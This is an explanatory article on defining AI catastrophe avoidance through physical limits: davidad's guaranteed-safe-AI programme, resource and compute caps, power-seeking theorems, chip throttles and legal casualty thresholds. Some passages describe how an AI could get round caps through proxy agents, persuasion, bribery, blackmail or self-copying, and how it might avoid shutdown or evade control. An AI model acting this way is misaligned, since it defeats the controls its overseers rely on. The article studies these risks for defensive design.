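# Whether catastrophe avoidance can be specified as physical outcome constraints

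## What it means to define catastrophe in physical terms

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm, including human extinction. Part of the field works on specification, which means stating, precisely enough for a computer, which effects of a powerful AI system are acceptable. One family of proposals does this with a short list of physical limits, which might cap the energy the system uses, the computing power it acquires, or the number of people killed or injured while it runs. The main attraction of this approach is that engineers can measure energy and count deaths without first settling what makes a life go well.

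A leading version comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as "davidad", who founded a research programme on the subject at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. His target is existential safety, meaning the avoidance of human extinction and of the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. He chose this target because it is much narrower than creating a good world.

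### Why leave human values out

An AI system that solves open-ended problems needs a formal statement of what counts as solving them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that it is hard to write one that matches what the designers meant, and researchers have observed mismatches in existing systems. Having a machine learn human values from examples is also difficult. The usual method, reward learning, uses people's behaviour or stated preferences to infer a formula that scores outcomes. For most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would not single out one formula, and the result depends heavily on assumptions about how behaviour reflects preference.

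Dalrymple's 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, begins its list with "Value is fragile and hard to specify". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts 24 research agendas under that heading. Dalrymple proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe instead of value, and perhaps adding a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. This assumes that avoiding extinction and other actively bad outcomes can be separated from getting everything people want, as *Safety First* suggests it might be. If so, humanity could secure the first aim now and take its time over the second.

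Another drawback of defining catastrophe in terms of values is that a computer needs a model of how people judge to predict whether they would approve of an outcome. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged caution about AI designs that rely on such models. One reason for caution is that a system that has learned little about people is less likely to find a plan that works by tricking them. A physical limit only partly solves this problem. It keeps the model of human judgement out of the specification, but the AI may still contain one, since a system that works among people or under their supervision will learn about them anyway.

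Physical quantities have another advantage for people who want AI to stay within science and engineering. Dalrymple expects physical phenomena to remain the same even if AI transforms the world around them, and he notes that scientific explanations tend to be compact enough for people to understand. A joule would keep its meaning in a society full of new kinds of minds, where what "dignity" requires could become very unclear. Engineers also already work this way, routinely proving that the controller of a drone or a robot will keep it inside a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI to move from trial and error to calculated risk in the same way.

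Defining catastrophe in physical terms still requires value judgements. Somebody must decide how many injuries are too many and how small a chance of disaster is small enough, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such choices to collective deliberation. But these judgements can be expressed as numbers that the public can debate, without anyone having to formalise a theory of the good. Dalrymple also concedes that the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify. He thinks the difficulty lies in connecting high-level concepts such as "person" or "injury" to the physical mechanisms through which an AI could affect them.

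### Acts, outcomes and goals

Suppose an AI system might help to start a pandemic. An act constraint would ban a kind of action by the system, such as placing orders with any company that synthesises DNA, regardless of the consequences. An outcome constraint is a condition that the state or history of the world must meet, whatever actions led there. For example, it could require that no engineered pathogen infects anyone while the system operates.

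An inspector can check the ban on orders just by reading the system's messages, but the system could easily get around it by persuading a laboratory technician to place the order. The condition on infections covers every route, including ones that nobody thought of. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, argues that rules about an AI's inputs and outputs can define some useful properties, such as resistance to maliciously altered inputs, but cannot define any kind of physical safety. The same text may be harmless or deadly depending on who reads it and what equipment they own.

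This breadth of outcome constraints has two drawbacks. Someone has to predict how the AI's outputs will affect the world. The constraint can also be breached without any help from the AI, for example when a terrorist group releases its own pathogen.

Dalrymple wants the conditions to apply to a trajectory, a possible history of the world over a stated period. He warns that if only the final state counts, the ends may always justify the means. For example, if the condition were that the population on 31 December must be no smaller than on 1 January, a system that killed a million people and arranged a million extra births would pass. A condition on the whole year can count the deaths as they occur. Because his trajectories record the AI's actions alongside the states of the world, the same mathematics can express constraints on acts, and whether a constraint applies to acts or outcomes depends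 on what one chooses to specify.

A constraint also differs from a goal. If the goal is to minimise deaths, there is always more to do, such as closing another road or keeping another person under observation. The constraint "no more than ten deaths" only sorts histories into acceptable and unacceptable, without ranking them further. Dalrymple and colleagues include this difference in their definition of a safety specification, the mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A specification may include a score with an upper limit but no open-ended evaluation of the world, and it must be possible to satisfy it completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

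Optimization pressure matters because every measurable quantity on the list is a proxy for something harder to define. A proxy can track harm well in ordinary circumstances but stop tracking it once a capable system searches for ways to raise the number. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the specification has a ceiling that the system can reach, the system has no incentive to raise the number beyond it.

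That argument holds for the specification by itself, but an AI system will normally also have a task. If the task is open-ended ("make as much steel as possible"), the system will push against the limits in search of more steel and find any gaps in them. This is why Dalrymple's list of tasks includes the word "bounded". The amount of clean water has to be fixed so that the whole assignment, both limits and task, can come to an end.

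### Two ways to write a limit

Proposers write such limits in two standard forms. One of them gives a trajectory τ a score f(τ) that can never exceed 0, and requires the score to equal 0. Dalrymple has an analogy that serves as an example, which Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, report: a person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage their hearing, provided the sound stays below 80 decibels. Let L(τ) be the loudest level the concert reaches, and define

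f(τ) = −max(0, L(τ) − 80).

Concerts that peak at 72 and 79 decibels both score 0, so the quieter one earns nothing extra. A concert that peaks at 92 scores −12 and fails. When a specification has several such scores, all of them must be 0. Because none can rise above 0, extra safety in one respect cannot make up for a shortfall in another. A limit of this kind guarantees little, since a concert can score 0 even if the music is bad.

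The other form is a bound on probability, P(harm) ≤ ε, where ε (epsilon) is the small probability of harm that people have agreed to tolerate. In one version, from Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, harm means an injury that a person would have escaped had the AI done nothing. For example, an AI that runs the cranes in a port might have ε set at 0.0001, or one chance in ten thousand per year. The chance of an injury might be 0.00002 if the dockworkers keep to the marked paths, 0.00005 if they cut corners, and 0.0002 if they ignore the alarms. The average of the three is 0.00009, which would pass.

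Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour as nondeterministic. The model lists things people might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the limit must hold for every item. The port would fail this test because its worst case is 0.0002, twice the permitted figure. They hope this approach will avoid the need for a detailed model of minds. No one has to know what dockworkers are thinking, as long as the list includes what they actually do. However, a wider list makes the limit harder to meet.

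The two forms can be combined as P(f(τ) < 0) ≤ ε, which requires the probability that the score falls below zero to be no more than a small number ε. Allowing this small probability is more realistic than requiring certainty, and it also gives a system less reason to seek power. Dalrymple observes that in an uncertain world a system can always make a desired outcome a little more probable by gaining more power, so he would cap the probability that earns credit, at 98% for instance. A modest plan that succeeds with probability 98.5% would then earn the same credit as one that reaches 99.9% by taking over the electricity grid.

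### Guaranteed safe AI

A limit is useful only if someone can show that a particular system will keep to it. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that try to show this using three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

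In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of an AI policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For the cranes, the number is the worst-case probability of injury, and the permitted range is 0 to 0.0001. The guarantee can be no more reliable than the world model it depends on.

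The authors rank specifications on a scale of eight levels, according to how much safety each would give if someone managed to implement it.

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
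| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks tie some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI assembles from parts, with humans auditing every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at the cost of much effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

A single physical limit, such as a cap on energy or decibels, is at level 3. Limits that mention people or injuries are harder to place, because something has to determine which arrangements of matter count as a person. If a trained neural network classifies them, the specification is at level 4. A list meant to exclude every existential catastrophe, with each term defined by hand in physical terms, would be at level 6, or level 5 if AI drafted it. All of these specifications fall short of level 7.

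ARIA took up the framework in 2024, and its *Safeguarded AI* page puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a check that blocks anything without a verified guarantee. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had dropped plans to fund specialised machine-learning work because AI capabilities had advanced faster than he expected. He has since become the programme's technical advisor. In the May 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, his successor as director, Nora Ammann, judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and has made cybersecurity the initial focus.

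The limits have kept the same form despite the change. Ammann still gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. She adds that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A proof that a firewall meets its specification would still be weak evidence for the separate conjecture that some list of limits could keep humanity safe.

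### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" means "concerning duty" and usually goes with rules about acts, but his conditions apply to trajectories. He conjectures that there is a set of features of finite trajectories in a world model, a set that humans can understand, in which each feature takes a value in (−∞, 0], that is, 0 or any negative number. The hypothesis then makes two claims about the features f₁, …, fₙ:

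- **Sufficiency.** People can be reasonably confident that if every fᵢ(τ) is near 0, existential safety is highly probable.
- **Feasibility.** With technologies within scientific reach, it is possible, with high probability, to bring every fᵢ(τ) to 0.

It is easy to write physical conditions that are sufficient to rule out catastrophe, or ones that are feasible to meet, if they don't have to be both. If nobody died of any cause for a year, humanity would not go extinct that year, but no technology could meet that condition. Humanity effortlessly meets the condition that the Earth stays in its orbit, which would exclude almost no catastrophe that anyone fears. Each added condition makes sufficiency more plausible and feasibility less so. Dalrymple is betting that some property can satisfy both requirements. He pictures a property Q that is weaker than the full set of principles humanity would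 endorse on ideal reflection but stronger than "don't kill everyone", and he thinks the gap between those two is vast enough to contain something suitable. In his comments on the 2022 proposal, Q also includes a minimum of good things, such as access for everyone to resources that would sustain at least their previous standard of living.

Dalrymple wrote that if any hypothesis in his plan failed, it would fail detectably before deployment, and the result would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. This is believable for feasibility, since the search would find no plan that passes. But if sufficiency fails because the list omits a necessary condition, a verifier will certify a disastrous plan, because the plan does satisfy the list. Dalrymple's safeguard is to have AI services generate imaginary histories that meet every listed condition but that people would still abhor, so that the drafters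 can add what they forgot. This should catch many omissions, but it reintroduces human judgement at the drafting stage, and the list will be only as complete as the search for these histories was thorough.

A list of limits that is good enough for a trajectory lasting a month may be inadequate for one lasting thirty years, because slow harms have time to add up. Kolly and Segerie, whose account Dalrymple proofread, describe him as optimistic about conditions that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until a better solution arrives, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet the 2022 proposal contemplates a time limit of "some number of decades" for the AI's top-level policy.

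Dalrymple's optimism rests partly on other researchers' work on the boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. In a January 2023 comment reproduced in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, he called defending such boundaries a target "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. His more general reason is a comparison with law. He argues that over history, without agreeing on what is good, societies drew increasingly formal bright lines around things that are definitely bad, and that this seems to have done a great deal to reduce bad things overall.

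The comparison with criminal law supports the modest point that an incomplete list of prohibitions can be worth having, but it supports the hypothesis less well. Criminal law mostly forbids acts, such as killing a person, rather than states of affairs, such as a high death rate. Courts interpret it case by case, and legislatures amend it after someone exploits a gap. Nobody would be left to amend the list after an extinction, so its conditions would have to be good enough the first time, against a system that may be far better than any human lawyer at finding gaps.

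Critics raise four main objections. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* holds that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure existential safety, because it would leave out serious harms. Many of the limits depend on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and there is no agreement on which alternative to use. Limits strict enough to exclude catastrophe may also forbid much of the useful work that people would want a powerful AI to do. And the world may be too complicated for anyone to predict or check whether an AI system is keeping within the limits.

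## Limits on energy, matter and computing power

The simplest physical limit to specify is a resource bound, a cap on the energy, matter, money or computing power that an AI system may use or acquire. It doesn't require defining a person or an injury. The idea is that taking over the world would require a lot of resources, so a system that can never acquire many should be unable to do it.

### What a resource bound counts

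"No more than 100 megawatts" is only the beginning of a bound. Its drafters must also settle where the limit applies, over what period, and what makes a given megawatt the AI's. Write R(τ) for the AI's total over a trajectory τ, and C for the cap. In the score form that Dalrymple uses, the bound is

f(τ) = −max(0, R(τ) − C).

Nearly all the difficulty lies in defining R.

Suppose a system's energy use is capped at 876 gigawatt-hours per calendar year, the amount it would use by drawing a steady 100 megawatts. The system could sit idle all year, use the whole allowance in one hour and still comply. During that hour it would draw 876 gigawatts, more than the average output of all the power stations in the United States. A cap on the rate at every moment prevents this, but a rate cap alone lets a system run at its limit for fifty years. Energy therefore needs a cap on the total as well as on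 the rate. Money, chips and copies of the AI persist after someone acquires them, so the natural cap for these is on the amount held at any moment.

The region a limit covers matters for a similar reason. A limit on one data centre can be checked by reading its meter, but a system can stay under that limit by renting a second data centre. A worldwide cap would prevent this, but there is no meter for worldwide use.

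| Resource | What the cap could measure | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Joules used in a period, or peak watts | A spark that starts a forest fire |
| Matter | Kilograms moved, or kilograms held | A small valve that empties a reservoir |
| Computing power | Operations performed, or operations per second available | A better algorithm that gets more from each operation |
| Money | Sums spent, or the highest balance | A company whose manager follows the AI's advice |
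| Copies of the AI | Number running at once | A smaller model trained to imitate the original |

The hardest choice is whether to limit the resources an AI system uses, possesses or controls. Control here means the most that the system could direct to some purpose if it tried. For example, an AI system that schedules a shipping company's fleet might use only a few kilowatts for its servers and own nothing, so a cap on use or possession would barely affect it, but a cap on control would count the ships. Control is what matters for a takeover, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure, because it includes what the system could have done and meters record only what happened.

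### The argument from resource acquisition

The case for these caps runs as follows:

1. Resources help with almost any ambitious goal, so a capable AI system with such a goal will tend to acquire them.
2. Taking control from humanity requires a large amount of resources.
3. So a system under a low enough cap cannot take control.

The conclusion rests on the second premise. The first explains why anyone should expect an uncapped system to acquire too much.

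The computer scientist Steve Omohundro is its best-known early defender. In a 2008 lecture, published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these would help it play more chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

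LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. But the inference Bostrom marks with "therefore" is a more serious difficulty. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims: that resources are useful for most goals, that agents usually pursue them, and that agents pursue them so far as to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the support is for the first.

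Several researchers have tried to supply the missing steps with mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide a model universe into regions. An agent can spend resources in each region, sometimes extracting more than it spent, and tries to maximize the score of the universe's final state. Suppose it could score 100 elsewhere without touching the region where humans live, or 130 elsewhere by using that region's resources, and that its concern for the human region can change the score by at most 20. Since 130 is greater than 100 + 20, the paper's theorem implies that every optimal strategy takes resources from the humans. The theorem would no longer apply if the agent's concern could change the score by 40.

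They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, where "burning" a bit releases one unit of energy and the agent uses energy to turn other bits into 1s. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it burns every bit there, or all but one, provided there is enough work to do elsewhere. They reject the reply that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space holds more energy, since the AI would still gain by using any nearby source that yields more energy than it takes to collect. They estimate that sunlight alone provides around 10 million joules per square metre of land per day.

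The model assumes an agent that finds the best possible strategy for getting as much as possible of something. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that real systems will fall short of this, and name limited goals as one way to avoid the danger. But they add that settling for a "good enough" result might not be safe, since building a second, powerful agent is a reliable way to get one.

The most influential theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves step by step through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

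POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

In this formula, R(s) is the reward in s itself, V* is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down can only stay in one state, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine such states the average is 9/10, so an agent with more options has more power.

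Turner and colleagues then prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. They compare all the reward functions that can be made by shuffling any given function's rewards among the states. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, at least as many of these shuffles favour settling somewhere else as favour settling in a given shutdown state. When there are several other places to settle, more than half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown for some reward functions. The result applies to the video game Pac-Man, where dying rules out every other possibility, although most of the shuffled rewards don't resemble the game's real score.

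The theorems do not fully support the first premise. They cover perfect decision-making in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. They also concern options, whereas a resource bound is about hoarding. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone. They also acknowledge that designers do not pick goals by shuffling rewards.

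Thorstad develops this last point with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep in many different ways and can never leave. The same theorem implies that most shuffles now favour going there. If the agent would in fact go there, adding such a network is an easy fix for the danger. But if it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. This seems to be a sound criticism of using the theorem to forecast what agents will do.

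In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of this thesis. He argues that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its ultimate goals. For example, whether a mine gives an agent more power than a newspaper depends on the agent's plan. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any plan. A cap is meant to keep systems from reaching that position.

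The first premise is therefore strong as a claim about what is useful but much weaker as a forecast of what AI systems will do. That may be enough to justify a precaution, because a cap set above what a task needs does not hinder a system that seeks no resources beyond the task.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the large resources involved in any takeover need not belong to whoever takes over. The plotters in a military coup rarely own an army, so they need the officers of an existing one to obey them for a few days, using trucks and fuel that the state bought for other purposes. An AI system with few resources of its own could likewise gain the use of other people's through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. A cap also doesn't stop the system from doing more with what it has. Omohundro's *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) lists the efficient use of resources as a drive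 alongside their acquisition, and a system that has reached its limit has a strong reason to economise.

For a cap C to work, then, two inequalities must hold at once:

resources needed for useful work ≤ C < resources needed for the cheapest catastrophe.

### A smelter and a forged message

Energy use is a poor guide to whether an action could cause a catastrophe. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 megawatts. It uses 3.5 × 10¹³ joules a day and, with ordinary precautions, harms few people. A phone transmitting at one watt for five seconds uses only 5 joules, but it can send a forged message that convinces a government it is under nuclear attack. An energy cap low enough to stop that message would also stop the smelter, which uses 5 joules in about twelve billionths of a second.

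A defender of the cap could reply that if the limit applies to the history of the world, R should include the energy that the war releases. A hundred warheads of 100 kilotons each release about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ joules. The smelter uses as much in a little over three years, so a cap on the running total still cannot distinguish the war from the smelter. A cap on energy released per hour can distinguish them, because the smelter uses 1.4 × 10¹² joules in an hour and the warheads release about thirty thousand times as much.

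The better accounting therefore covers a nuclear war but not an engineered pandemic, because a virus spreads on the energy that its hosts get from food. No single energy cap, whatever period it covers, both allows heavy industry and excludes the catastrophes that need the least energy.

Still, an energy cap excludes some disasters very well. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight, a system limited to one gigawatt worldwide could harvest only as much light as falls on less than nine square kilometres. It could not strip the biosphere for power or cover a continent with factories, regardless of its goals or intelligence. Dalrymple's hypothesis concerns a list of conditions, and an energy cap could belong on that list because it blocks this one route to catastrophe.

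Drafters can also set caps by task. The smelter's controller would get 400 megawatts, all of it wired to the smelting cells, and no connection to the outside world. This follows the principle of least privilege from computer security, which holds that each program should have only the information and resources its legitimate purpose requires. The missing connection, rather than the power cap, would stop the forged message. An assistant whose legitimate purpose includes writing messages would keep its connection and could still send a forged message.

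### Resources in other people's hands

Omohundro anticipated in his lecture that an AI system would treat a restriction on itself as a problem to solve. He was discussing bans on self-improvement, and gave the example of a system that builds "proxy agents" to perform the computations it is forbidden to perform itself. The same workaround applies to resource limits. A system capped at one megawatt could persuade a company to run a thousand-megawatt project, or design a successor for someone else to build. A thousand copies of a system, each within a one-megawatt cap, can together draw a thousand megawatts.

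Counting everything that people do under the AI's influence would be too strict. An AI weather forecast changes the routes of thousands of aircraft, and if all their fuel counted toward the system's cap, it would exceed the cap on its first day of use. Counting only what people use at the AI's request would exclude that fuel, but it would also miss an AI that manipulates people without explicitly asking for anything. Counting only the extra fuel would require knowing what the airlines would have burned without the forecast.

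Whichever rule the drafters pick, somebody must model the AI's proxies. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. A model of a building could be enough for a cap on the AI's own servers, but a cap that includes proxies requires a model that also covers suppliers, customers, employees and other AI systems.

Evaluations from 2025 give some idea of how far AI systems could get without such helpers. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks that a self-copying system would have to manage, including raising money and renting servers. Given ten attempts, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud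 servers but struggled with the identity checks that financial and cloud companies run on new customers.

*Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, tested whether models could make money over a longer period. Each model got $500 and a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against about $840 for a person who tried it once. But every model had runs that failed after a small misunderstanding, such as misreading a delivery date. Much stronger models have appeared since, so both results are best treated as lower bounds on what models can do now. The obstacle that stood out in *RepliBench*, proving one's identity, disappears if a human accomplice opens the account.

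### Limits built into chips

One way to deal with accomplices is to put the limit in the hardware, where it applies to everyone. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose chips that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a formal specification. Such a chip would run only software that carries its own proof of compliance. Finding these proofs may take a powerful AI, but checking them is easy, and the authors cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. Whether a proof can cover a physical device is itself in dispute. If it can, the chip could enforce three kinds of limit:

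- **Place.** The chip contains a verified positioning module and refuses to work outside a permitted area.
- **Time.** The chip contains a verified clock, and each AI program has an expiry date after which it will not run.
- **Throughput.** The chip needs a steady supply of cryptographic permits to keep working. A regulator issues them to an approved project, which distributes them among its machines.

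The throughput limit, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, restricts how fast a project can compute by rationing the permits its chips need to run. Suppose a project has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and each permit covers 10¹⁸ operations. At full speed, the project needs 3,600 permits an hour, so a regulator that issues 1,800 an hour holds it to half speed. If the permits also expire after an hour, the regulator can shut the project down within an hour by issuing no more. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria that are bred to need a rare chemical and so die if they escape.

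A cap on a machine has advantages over a cap on the world. The chip can count its own operations, so R no longer depends on interpretation. The limit holds regardless of the AI's goals or who owns the chip, and any server a person rents on the AI's behalf has the same limit. Nobody has to define harm first, which is how proponents answer critics who call the work premature.

However, the cap restricts only the machine, not what the permitted operations accomplish. A model that performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word fragment could write a 700-fragment forgery with 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 1/7,000 of one permit. The cap also doesn't apply to chips without the throttle, including all the ordinary chips already in use. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose a global standard under which chip factories would refuse to sell to anyone who fails the checks, and they accept that this might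 be very expensive.

The authors also want the devices to have sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys, but they note that an attacker could trigger these sensors deliberately to disable the hardware. Sensors can also be fooled, so a positioning module would need independent readings to check against. Whoever issues the permits becomes a target for the persuasion and blackmail that the scheme was meant to withstand. To address this, the authors propose building the procedures for changing the rules, such as voting, into secure hardware as well.

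They would extend the same treatment to machines that are dangerous in themselves. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. This addresses the risk of a pandemic, which an energy cap does not, but the specification has to define which DNA is dangerous, and that is harder than counting operations.

### Computing thresholds in law

Legislators already measure the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), but they use it as a trigger for regulation rather than as a limit. Under the European Union's AI Act, according to *Global AI Regulation Corpus May 2026* (2026), a model trained with at least 10²³ operations is presumed to be general-purpose, and 10²⁵ puts it in the "systemic risk" tier. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains that models in that upper tier are subject to duties to have a safety protocol and report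 incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often combine a high training threshold with a test based on revenue or computing cost. Most bills impose duties only on developers. An abandoned California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, which are well placed to notice if an AI system or its accomplice acquires a lot of it.

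These thresholds differ from a resource bound in two ways. A developer may cross one as long as it then does what the law requires. A threshold also counts only the computation used to train the model, so it does not limit what the finished system may later use or acquire. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Once training ends, the same chips can run copies of the model indefinitely without adding to the count.

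The thresholds also become outdated quickly. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He said leading models now take roughly 10²⁷, so the rule would burden smaller developers whose models use a hundredth as much. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they allow more capable models to stay below the threshold. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a fixed threshold will exempt models as capable as those that once needed 32 times the threshold. A fixed cap on computing power would have the same weakness, and more would depend on it.

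Congress has not settled on a numerical limit for computing power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and one would require a licence before release. Whether a model is blocked would depend on the evaluators' judgement, which a count of computing operations cannot replace.

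## Thresholds of deaths and damage in law and company policy

Some of the AI laws that set thresholds for computing operations also set casualty thresholds. A casualty threshold is a number of deaths or injuries above which an event qualifies as a catastrophe, and AI laws usually add an alternative threshold for damage in dollars. These thresholds come with clauses that define which deaths count, because no one could comply without that definition.

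### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models above the state's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

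- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would exceed the threshold. Damage is counted separately, so an attack that killed or seriously injured 45 people and caused $900 million in damage would exceed neither threshold.

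The definition excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. A separate clause disregards losses in the value of shares, so a forged press release that cut a company's market value by $50 billion would not meet the dollar threshold.

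SB 53 therefore requires both an outcome, the deaths or losses, and one of a list of acts. Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant misreads a pressure gauge, the engineers on duty approve its plan, and the explosion kills 200 people. The risk of such an explosion is not "catastrophic" under the act, even though the toll is about four times the threshold, because nobody built a weapon, humans were supervising, and the system did not evade anyone's control.

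New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. An amendment replaced New York's wording with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Material contribution is easier to show, because a company that guards its model carelessly may contribute materially to an attack that was never probable. But the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

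The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and their large-scale effects on, for example, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no number of deaths as a threshold. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns the act's duties into commitments that companies can sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of these duties: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. The code names four risks for every signatory to consider: the kinds of weapons California lists, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

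The code's drafters explained in *AI Act Documents* that systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a model could leave the systemic-risk category because rivals had overtaken it, even if it remained as dangerous as before. The threshold for reporting an incident is much lower. One death can make an incident "serious" under the AI Act, and an incident can also be reportable without harm to people. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

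### What the companies count

In its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies set thresholds for capabilities that would pose severe risk, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and the developer adds safeguards once a model has such a capability. Developers use a definition of severe harm mainly to choose which capabilities to monitor.

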